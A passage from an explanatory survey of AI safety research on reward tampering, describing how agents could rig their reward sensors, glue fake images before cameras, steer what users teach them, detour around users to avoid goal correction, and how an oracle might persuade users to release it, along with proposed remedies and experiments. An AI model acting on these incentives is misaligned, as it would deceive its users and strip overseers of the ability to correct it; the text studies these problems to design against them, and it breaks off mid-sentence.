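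The remedy is the one Schmidhuber proposed, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At step t, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[ R(Sₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + R(Sₜ₊₂; Θₜ) + … ].

Here S is the position of everything on the grid except the parameters, and Θₜ is the current setting of the parameters. Stepping on a parameter square changes Θₜ₊₁, which doesn't appear in the formula. To benefit from changing the parameters, the agent would have to change Θₜ, which is already fixed when it acts.

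This works only if the agent can apply its reward function to imagined states. That is often feasible because the reward function is usually a computer program, though the program has to accept states as the agent represents them. Having a model of the world isn't enough, because many model-based agents learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. If such an agent wanders onto a parameter square a few times, it will learn that tampering increases its reward, and a better model will let it predict this more accurately.

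In the paper's worked example, an agent has two actions left, and an expert has told it to collect diamonds, which is what the user wants. An attempt to collect a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while an attempt to collect a rock always succeeds. The agent can also visit a fool, who always says "rock", and its reward function follows the advice it heard last. Trying for a diamond twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Visiting the fool and then collecting a rock has an expected reward of 0 + 1 = 1, so a standard reinforcement learner visits the fool. An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function gives the second plan a value of 0, because a rock isn't a diamond, so it tries for diamonds.

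The designer still has to decide what the agent should assume about its own later choices. A time-inconsistency-aware (TI-aware) agent takes into account that changing its reward function will change what it does later. It plans backwards from the last step to the present, working out what it would do at each step under each possible reward function. A TI-unaware agent plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later choices. These correspond, respectively, to the realistic and ignorant agents of 2016.

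In the fool example, both agents reject the visit, but for different reasons. The TI-unaware agent values visiting the fool and then trying for a diamond at 0.25, because it expects to stick to the plan. The TI-aware agent values the same plan at 0, because it knows it would collect a rock. Both prefer the honest plan, valued at 0.5, but the TI-unaware agent stays away only because the visit wastes a turn. If the fool called out his advice as the agent passed, the TI-unaware agent wouldn't try to avoid him.

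The diagram for the TI-aware agent contains the path

action now → next reward function → next action → later state → reward,

where the reward at the end is the one given by the present function. The next action doesn't count as the agent's own here, since a different goal may drive it. The agent therefore has an incentive to control its next reward function, and it does so by preserving the present one. The TI-unaware agent plans as if the next reward function had no effect on the next action. This breaks the path, so the agent has no incentive to change the function or to protect it. As with the visitor who paid for rock-loving code, this fails if the reward function affects the world by some other route. For example, other agents might read it before deciding whether to make a deal.

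### Tampering with the function's inputs

A robot can also leave its reward function alone and glue a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. If the function takes camera images as input, using the present function doesn't prevent this, because it also gives a high score to a picture of diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues think it is much harder to apply the same approach to the agent's camera, by having the agent judge the future according to how the camera works now, before anyone glues anything to it. The reward function is a program that the designers can give the agent, but the relation between the world and a camera image is complicated and mostly outside their control.

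Some designs make the reward depend on what the agent believes about the state of the world, much as Hibbard's model-based utility functions do, so a robot gains nothing from a picture it knows to be fake. Its observations matter to it only as information for later decisions, so it has a reason to keep its camera clean but no reason to cover it.

This raises the worry that the agent will tamper with its beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make you believe your life was perfect. An agent that maximised the number of diamonds it will believe exist would choose to enter such a machine. The proposed agent instead judges its actions by its present beliefs about what the future will contain. Its present model predicts more diamonds from gathering them than from altering its memory, so it gathers them.

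The two principles fit into one formula. The agent maximises

E[ R(Bₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + R(Bₜ₊₂; Θₜ) + … ],

where each B is a belief about a future state, computed with the agent's present model of the world, and Θₜ again gives the present reward function. It needs both parts. Suppose our diamond gatherer has a third option, which is to glue up a photograph of 1,000 diamonds. If it applies its present function to camera images, it will refuse to rewrite its goal but will choose the photograph, for a score of 1,000. If it applies whatever function is installed at the time to its beliefs, it will gain nothing from the photograph but will rewrite its goal and score 100. A TI-aware agent that applies its present function to its present beliefs gives both tricks a value of 0 and gathers its 20 diamonds.

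The design shares Hibbard's matching problem, since the reward has to depend on diamonds and not on pictures of them. It also faces a practical problem that looks like belief tampering. In many systems, one component learns a model of the world and another searches for plans that score well in it. The search may find plans that exploit mistakes in the model, so the agent predicts a high reward that it never receives. Everitt and colleagues argue that the system as a whole still has no incentive to corrupt its beliefs, and that an agent with this fault will usually be ineffective. This is reassuring about deliberate tampering, but an agent acting on a bad model can still do damage.

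### Protecting the goal from its designers

Preserving an agent's goal is good only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues give the example of writing a reward function for a lift. If the designers penalise waiting time, the optimal lift picks people up promptly but never lets them out. If they add travel time to the penalty, it doesn't collect people from the upper floors when it is busy. Penalising the square of the total time produces sensible behaviour. The designers needed two corrections, and a TI-aware lift able to foresee them would have had a reason to prevent both.

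A later version of the grid example, which Kaddour and colleagues reproduce, includes this problem. The robot's reward function wrongly favours rocks at first. The user is on one square and corrects the function when the robot passes. The robot can get more reward by going around the user. A TI-aware robot that currently values rocks will take that detour because it knows what the correction would do.

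Everitt and colleagues had already acknowledged this drawback in 2016, along with two others. The theorem that protects a good goal also protects an unfinished one, so an agent that is supposed to learn its goal over time may change itself to stop learning. Its current estimate of the goal gives it no reason to adopt a different one. If its designers make it try random actions to discover mistakes in its model, it may also remove that part of its program, since random actions usually lower its expected utility.

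Everitt and colleagues call the TI-unaware agent weakly corrigible, meaning that it has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. But it also has no incentive to preserve the user's ability to do so. It won't repair a broken communication channel, and it will cross the parameter squares if they lie on the shortest route, even though this reverses its goal. It may also do things that no later correction can undo. For example, it might be able to start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Even if it knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change its reward function after that, it starts the process, because its current function rewards every diamond. By the time the correction comes, neither the agent nor the user can switch the process off.

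Designers could try to write the missing caution into the reward function, for example by penalising the robot for stepping on the parameter squares. This is easy on a small grid, but Everitt and colleagues leave open whether it can work in a complicated environment. They also note that one agent could combine the two designs, ignoring future changes to its reward function but guarding its model of the world against damage. An agent that protects its reward function from accidents and hackers while accepting changes from the user, however, needs some way to tell these changes apart. Utility indifference is meant to remove the motive to resist correction in another way, by adjusting the utility function so that the agent expects the same value whether or not a correction comes.

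### Agents that make mistakes

The 2016 theorem assumes a perfectly rational agent, but real agents have limited computing power. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents with limited rationality. The ability to self-modify can make these agents' performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign those that started out aligned.

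They consider four imperfections: the agent doesn't always choose the best action, its values differ slightly from human ones, its model of the world is inaccurate, or it discounts the future at the wrong rate. Each undermines the earlier argument. An agent with an inaccurate model may not foresee what a rewrite will do, and foreseeing this was one of the three conditions. An agent that discounts too steeply may accept a new program that gathers a few diamonds now but loses many later. The size of the effect depends on the type and degree of imperfection.

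Discounting also helps explain how a small error can become a large one. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent will settle for any plan whose discounted value today is within 0.1 diamonds of the best. A diamond 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of a diamond now. A rewrite that loses 19 diamonds at that step therefore seems to lower the plan's value by just under 0.1, and the agent may install it. If it couldn't rewrite itself, it would reach step 50, give those diamonds their full value and avoid nearly all of the loss. But an agent that has rewritten itself is already running the new program by then, and no longer has the judgement that would have caught the mistake.

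This makes it more important to keep an imperfect agent away from its own code, even if the agent has no motive to tamper with it. Tětek and colleagues point out that this is hard because an agent can also modify itself indirectly, by exploiting a bug or influencing its operator.

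## What can an agent learn from reward data that may be false?

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to tamper with that function. But if the agent has to learn the function from rewards, some of those rewards may be false before it has tampered with anything. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked when an agent can still find out what its designers want. In one of their examples, a house robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The sensor then reports the maximum reward, so the shower seems to the robot to be the best place in the house.

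### True and observed rewards

The simplified textbook model, in which the agent sees the full state of its world, is called a Markov decision process. Everitt and colleagues add a second reward to it. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which the designers want maximised, and an observed reward R̂(s), which the agent receives. A corruption function C connects the two:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In most rooms the corruption function C_s leaves the reward unchanged, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor the corruption function. This model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, covers software bugs, badly chosen rewards and deliberate tampering. In the boat race, for example, the observed reward is high on the loop where the boat circles, but the true reward there is 0.

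Corruption of this kind is harder to handle than random noise. Suppose a checker marks right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but randomly flips each mark 20% of the time. Right answers still average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so an agent can learn the difference if it tries often enough. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes a similar calculation for a group of answers that a model learns from together. In the simplest case, random flips with a probability p below one half multiply the expected learning signal by 1 − 2p, which shrinks it but doesn't change its direction.

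But the error doesn't average out when a shower always reports a reward of 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that reward language models in training. It finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while a model that learns to trigger a false "correct" can stop improving or collapse. In one experiment it describes, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with that checker got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker.

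### Why no agent does well without assumptions

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is the true reward it loses by not knowing the facts. Let G(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect in environment μ over t steps. Its regret there is

Reg(μ, π) = max G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. For example, if a robot earns 30 in a house where the best policy would earn 100, its regret is 70. Its worst-case regret, Reg(M, π), is the largest it could suffer in any environment in a class M.

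Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that M allows every true reward function and every corruption function. The impossibility theorem is that for every policy π, every starting state and every number of steps,

Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ × max Reg(M, π̌),

where the maximum runs over all policies π̌. In other words, the worst-case regret of even the cleverest agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

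The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward x becomes 1 − x. The corruption function also changes, so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its total true rewards in the two environments over t steps therefore add up to t, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other.

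For example, suppose the shower in a house reports a reward of 1 and the kitchen reports 0. The robot should stay in the shower if the reports are true and in the kitchen if both reports are inverted. If it spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, its average regret is 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. The larger of these is at least 0.5, which the robot can achieve by tossing a coin to choose a room. The worst policy has a regret of 1. More experience doesn't help, because both cases produce the same data.

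Everitt and colleagues point out that if any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. A designer therefore has to assume something about how rewards can be corrupted.

### Why a few false rewards are enough

A natural assumption is that most rewards are correct. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, such as those in the laboratory where the designers have checked the equipment, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state from any other and stay in any state, and many states have a high true reward.

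They consider two agents. One maximises observed reward, as a standard reinforcement learner does. The other maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, so it would avoid the shower if it had reason to think the sensor was broken. As long as q is at least 2, there are classes of easy environments in which the worst-case regret of both agents, averaged over time, approaches

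1 − 1/(number of risky states).

Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The agent explores them all and settles on one, say the state with an observed reward of 1. But its data also fit a world in which that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, so the assumption still holds. The agent gets 0.1 per step when it could get 1, so its regret is 0.9. With a hundred risky states, the regret could be 0.99.

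The second agent's favourite state depends on its starting beliefs, but the same construction works against nearly any beliefs that give it a single favourite. The agent can't learn which states are corrupt, because each state is the only source of information about its own reward.

This is a worst-case result. The second agent does well on average if corruption is distributed the way it expects. But the worst case is more plausible than it sounds, because an agent seeking high rewards is drawn to states whose rewards are falsely high, as in the boat race and the shower.

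An agent can also detect false rewards under a different assumption, that corruption is *spiky*, which roughly means that false rewards differ sharply from those of nearby states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) tested an agent that did this in two small grid environments. It earned an average true reward of 64, while a standard learner misled by the corrupt rewards earned 48. The detecting agent needed about twice as much data as one that could see the true rewards. A fault that raised rewards gradually from one state to the next would be harder to detect.

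### Checking one state from another

In standard reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only by being in the shower, so it never receives data that contradicts the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled data, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. In state s, the agent receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and R̂_s(s′), the reward of s′ as reported in s. The reward is left blank if the agent can't learn about s′ from s.

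Suppose a house has four rooms, and the robot knows that its data are unreliable in at most one of them. The table shows the reward reported to the robot for each room, depending on which room the robot is in at the time.

| Robot's location | Kitchen | Hall | Study | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Study | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

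A standard learner sees only the diagonal of this table (0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 1), so it moves into the shower and gets a true reward of 0. With decoupled data, the robot has three reports that the shower is worth 0 and one that it is worth 1. If the shower were worth 1, the other three rooms would all have to be corrupt, and the robot knows that at most one is. It concludes that the shower is worth 0 and stays in the kitchen.

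If two rooms could be corrupt, the reports might split two against two, and four rooms would not be enough. The theorem therefore requires that, for every state s′, one of two things is true:

- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from at least one safe state, or
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the correct ones always form a majority. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach every state from every other state and that the class of possible environments is countable. Under these conditions, some policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps, and the average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward tends to zero.

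A finite time can still be very long. The proof uses a robot that wanders at random and gives an upper bound of 4D × A²ᴰ × S³ steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. For four rooms with four actions, each leading straight to one room, the bound is 4,096 steps. If D were 10, the bound would be nearly 3 quadrillion. A robot that explored deliberately would be much faster, but the theorem doesn't give a practical learning method.

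The voting also requires that errors depend on where the agent is, as sensor faults do. If everyone describing the shower makes the same mistake, the majority will be wrong too. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational teachers and biased evaluations probably need different assumptions. AI judges commonly share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

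### What each kind of teaching supplies

This condition lets us compare methods of teaching an agent. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. In the cooperative version, the person and the agent act in the same environment and both try to maximise the person's reward, which only the person knows at first. In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of a situation. An agent might also learn values from news, novels and fairy tales.

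| Method | What the agent observes | States the data describe | Can it correct false reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | A number | The present state | Only if no state is corrupt, so there is nothing to correct |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A person's actions | States the person could have reached | Sometimes, depending on how many places the agent can learn from |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The person's action in the present state | States a few steps away | Often not |
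| Semi-supervised learning | A person's evaluation | Any state the person evaluates | Yes, if the agent can receive it in a safe state |
| Stories | Descriptions of events and their outcomes | Any state a story can describe | Yes, if the agent can hear stories in enough states |

Some researchers had argued that a cooperative agent would not be vulnerable, since it uses its sensors only to gather evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Everitt and colleagues built a counterexample, adapted here to the robot. The robot's camera shows its owner always trying to stay in the shower but ending up in the kitchen half the time. The camera may be faulty, and the owner wants to be in the kitchen but gets there only half the time, or the camera may work, and the owner wants to stay in the shower but manages it only half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the owner's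 behaviour in the kitchen doesn't help the robot tell which is true. If the robot thinks a working camera is more likely, it will choose the shower forever, even if the owner wants the kitchen.

This case is much more contrived than a short-circuited sensor, so cooperative agents may be less vulnerable than standard ones. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources of data, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

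### Tests on learning agents

The 2017 experiments tested only a fallback for when decoupled data isn't available, choosing at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. The agents moved around a 5 × 5 grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four other tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. One comparison agent used Q-learning with occasional random moves, and another used a "softmax" version, which chooses better-looking actions more often but not always. The table gives the average true reward.

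| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Random choice, best of three thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.765 |

Q-learning had an average observed reward of about 0.92 in every case, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The randomising agent earned more true reward, but its results varied widely between runs. An even choice among four good tiles and one corrupt one would bring an average of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, close to what it earned, but in a fifth of such choices the agent would pick the corrupt tile and stay there.

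In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a form of decoupling on neural networks. They used a simulated 3D world from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing one of them. At each step, the decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and asks an evaluator to score the other.

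Suppose the correct score is 1 for working and 0 for pushing the blocks, but a push adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that receives scores for the actions it performs gets 10 for pushing and 1 for working, so it learns to push. If the decoupled agent performs each action half the time, its pushes add an average of 5 to the scores for both actions. It receives an average of 6 for working and 5 for pushing, so it learns to work.

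The task was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. The best decoupled agent tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. An agent that received the true reward by a secure route also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent's tampering may well have been accidental.

Decoupling accounted for only part of the improvement. A matching agent without decoupling, scored on the actions it performed, tampered in 18% of episodes. Both agents learned from an evaluator that had already taken long-term consequences into account, so they maximised only the next score and had no reason to set up later chances to tamper. The evaluator was a network trained on the true reward, and human evaluators may judge consequences less well. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts the scores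 of all possible questions equally, so it would not cover an agent that could raise only the score for pushing blocks.

Independent data also help only if the agent interprets them correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested language models on a log of reported rewards. Either the payoffs might have swapped, or the reporter might have begun to invert every result. One verified record was enough to settle whether the reporter was honest. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, identified every lying reporter, but it called an honest one a liar 38% of the time even when nothing had changed. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so a model that can work through the problem might have a lower error rate.

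### Treating reward as evidence about a goal

Decoupled data can correct false rewards that an agent happens to encounter, but an agent may also produce false evidence on purpose. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already designed an agent to remove this incentive. The agent tries to maximise an unknown utility function and uses the reward signal to learn what it is. It keeps two sets of beliefs about each state s:

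- B(r | s) is the probability that it will receive reward r in s, taking into account anything it has done to its sensor.
- C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of s. The agent finds it by adding up the probabilities C(u) of all the utility functions u that assign r to s.

In one example, a chess agent is unsure what its designers want. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent can reach the neutral position or lose, and it can also set its sensor to report 1.

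This agent still cheats, even though it is learning about utility. If it loses and sets the sensor to 1, it will receive a reward of 1 in a lost position. Only the second utility function fits that evidence, so the agent expects to become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1, and because the neutral position is worth only 0, it loses deliberately and sets the sensor to 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent always makes the same choices as a standard reinforcement learner. Once it has seen reward r in a state, it rules out every utility function that doesn't assign r to that state, so it always treats the reward as the state's true utility.

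Their remedy is a consistency constraint. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that the action might lead to and every possible reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, because the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to 1 being the true utility. Losing with an honest sensor passes, because both probabilities are 1/3. The value of losing this way is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3. The neutral position also passes and has a value of 0, so the agent chooses it.

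For every permitted action a, the value simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

where B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to s, and the sum runs over all states and utility functions. The reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still change its mind after it sees a reward. It just can't choose an action that it expects to shift its beliefs in a particular direction, because its average belief after the reward must equal its belief now.

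The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering or work out from the agent's internal state whether its sensor is broken. The design also avoids the earlier problem of an agent refusing to learn in order to protect an unfinished goal, because this agent values actions by what it will believe after the reward arrives.

Everitt and Hutter compared the constrained agent with a reinforcement learner in a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions and 20 states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could report the true reward, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. The reinforcement learner always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent chose only from states that passed the test, and under most settings the sensor was accurate in all of those states. This confirms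 the calculation when each agent can go directly to any state, but it doesn't show that an agent could learn the necessary beliefs from experience.

### Why the constraint is hard to satisfy

The two sets of beliefs have to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, or the constraint will also forbid actions that leave it accurate. Suppose a move would lose the chess game but leave the sensor accurate. If the agent's model of the world gave a reward of 1 a probability of 0.4 after that move, while its beliefs about utility gave 1/3, the agent could not make the move. Models learned from data will rarely match exactly.

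Allowing a small difference, the obvious fix, restores some of the incentive to rig the sensor. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent could make a reward of 1 slightly more likely after a loss, which would raise the value of losing from about −0.33 to −0.23. Everitt and Hutter leave open how large a difference the design can tolerate.

Everitt and Hutter suggest two ways to make the beliefs agree. In the first, designers take the agent's reward predictions in a few states where they know the sensor is accurate, and solve for the probabilities of the utility functions. The number of states must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. In the simulation, with ten functions and seven rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. But the method needs a finite list of utility functions, and Everitt and Hutter don't know how well it works if none of them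 quite fits. In the second, designers start from the utility functions and specify how each state of the sensor changes the reward. A designer who could do that could tell the agent to maximise the true reward directly and would not need the constraint.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work. It assumes that at least one action passes the test. To show that the agent will learn the right utility function, they also assume that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. The robot in the shower violates this assumption, because its sensor broke by accident. A robot of this design would still need data from other rooms to discover the fault.

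The list of candidate utility functions can also cause trouble if it includes one that assigns each state whatever reward the sensor reports. Every reward the agent receives will fit this function, so experience can't rule it out, and an agent that gives it much weight still has a reason to tamper. The designer has to leave the function out or give it very little weight at the start. Replacing rewards with a person's actions or advice doesn't remove the underlying problem, because an agent that can alter its observations of the person can still steer itself towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

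## How can an agent be kept from steering what people teach it?

An agent that acts while it is still learning its goal may have a reason to influence what people teach it, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering. In one of their hypothetical examples, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife, then asks what the user would like.

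Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use a child's choice of career as their main example. The child doesn't know whether its goal should be to become a banker, which would bring a reward of 10, or a doctor, which is harder and would bring a reward of 1. It asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It will ask its mother because her answer leads to the higher reward, and so it in effect chooses its own goal.

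### Avoiding inconvenient answers

Armstrong (2015) had already analysed this problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, using an example based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which utility function is right.

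Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its present values, which are split evenly between cake and death. If it asks, it may hear "cake" and bake one, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or hear "death" and cause three, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and thereby protects its unfinished goal. If it instead judges each outcome by the values it will have after hearing the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks.

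But suppose the agent has worked out from earlier conversations that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question and causes three deaths, even though it knows what the answer would have been. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would make sacrifices to get its answer.

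Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and every action a,

E[ P(u is correct) after a ] = P(u is correct) now.

An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must therefore already value only cake, so it gains nothing by not asking. A Bayesian agent's beliefs about facts follow the same rule.

The rule has a loophole. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, but will find out before it acts. It can then produce three of the easier thing or one of the harder thing. A programmer is about to tell it that the right goal is whichever is harder. Hearing this would lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not listen. The rule allows the agent to avoid the news because the news leaves the probability of each goal at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold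 given any fact, such as "cakes are easy".

Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent in general that wouldn't steer what people teach it, and he thought the full condition might be too strong to be useful. An agent that met the condition would ask about its values only when the answer would help it make better decisions, and a bonus for curiosity would break the condition. As a cruder alternative, he proposed compensating the agent exactly whenever its utility function changes, so that it neither seeks nor resists the change. An agent compensated this way would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

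### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The 2020 paper defines two properties that a learning process can have. A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will learn:

E[ learned reward function | π ] is the same for every policy π.

This must hold from the start and from every later point. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only discovering facts about its environment μ, and those facts settle which reward function R is right:

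P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they don't appear in P(R | μ). Whether the child's questions have these properties depends on what it believes about its parents.

| The child's belief | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |
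| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Yes | No |
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say either | Yes | Yes |

In the middle case, each parent is equally likely to name either career, so the child can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, the career still depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the world determines which one is right.

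Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still fail badly. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess agent that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and should learn to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals. The process is unriggable because the swap leaves an even chance of each goal. But the agent will make the swap, because losing deliberately is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stricter 2015 rule would exclude this process, since once the coin has landed heads, the right goal depends on whether the agent made the swap.

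An agent with a riggable learning process may even sacrifice reward to steer what it is taught. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have been better whether the right career was banker or doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse for every reward function it might learn.

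The experimenters tested the career example with Q-learning in a small grid. The father stands one square from the agent, and the mother stands two squares away on the other side. Money and a stethoscope are also nearby. Each move lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, it values the two careers equally. The experimenters took the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose goal is set by what the mother would say if asked.

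| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

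In the top row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows. In the second row, it avoids hearing an answer it already knows and gets the wrong career.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so both properties require designers to settle a great deal in advance. Designers may also have to define what counts as "asking" and as "a parent", which is a version of the matching problem in Hibbard's design.

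Everitt and colleagues identify another drawback of uninfluenceable learning: a designer has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants and the situation in which the user gives it. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the true reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, if a designer wrongly gave the expert and the fool equal credibility, the agent would consult both and average their advice. It would have no incentive to tamper, but it would confidently pursue the wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues suggest letting the designers correct these likelihoods, and having the agent plan as if no correction will come.

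### What people would have taught

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and explain the method with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that was sealed in an envelope an hour ago can't change its goal, but an agent told to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. You can instead tell the agent to maximise what *would* have been in the envelope in an hour if you had never switched it on. The agent can still write a note, but it learns nothing from it about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

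Everitt and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It needs a safe policy, which might come from an agent trained in an isolated simulation to less than human ability. To evaluate a plan, the agent:

1. predicts the states and feedback that the plan would produce;
2. infers from all this evidence what the user probably wants;
3. predicts the feedback that the user would have given if the agent had followed the safe policy instead;
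4. works out a reward function from that imagined feedback; and
5. uses this function to score the states that the plan would really produce.

Suppose a user wants diamonds in the goal area but no rocks, and one diamond and three rocks are available. The fool approves of both. An agent that trusts all feedback can visit the fool, push everything into the goal area and get a reward of 1 + 3 = 4. The counterfactual agent knows that the safe policy stays in the part of the grid where only the expert can reach it, so it scores the same plan by the expert's advice, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. It prefers to push in only the diamond, which scores 1. It still has a reason to talk to the expert, because the answer is evidence of what the expert would have said under the safe policy.

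An ordinary learning rule is enough for step 4, because the imagined feedback comes from a world in which nobody tampered. Step 3 is harder, because the agent has to predict events that never happen. Everitt and colleagues expect this to take about as much computation as full Bayesian learning. The choice of safe policy also matters, because a user who has only watched a timid agent push diamonds around might never comment on the things a more capable agent could do.

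### An oracle that profits only from unread answers

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It can still affect the world through its answers, for example by making a prediction that comes true because people believe it, or by persuading its users to release it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the counterfactual idea to this problem in a way that needs no model of imaginary events.

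Occasionally, say one time in a hundred, a random event E hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. If F is the quantity to predict and o is the answer, the reward could be

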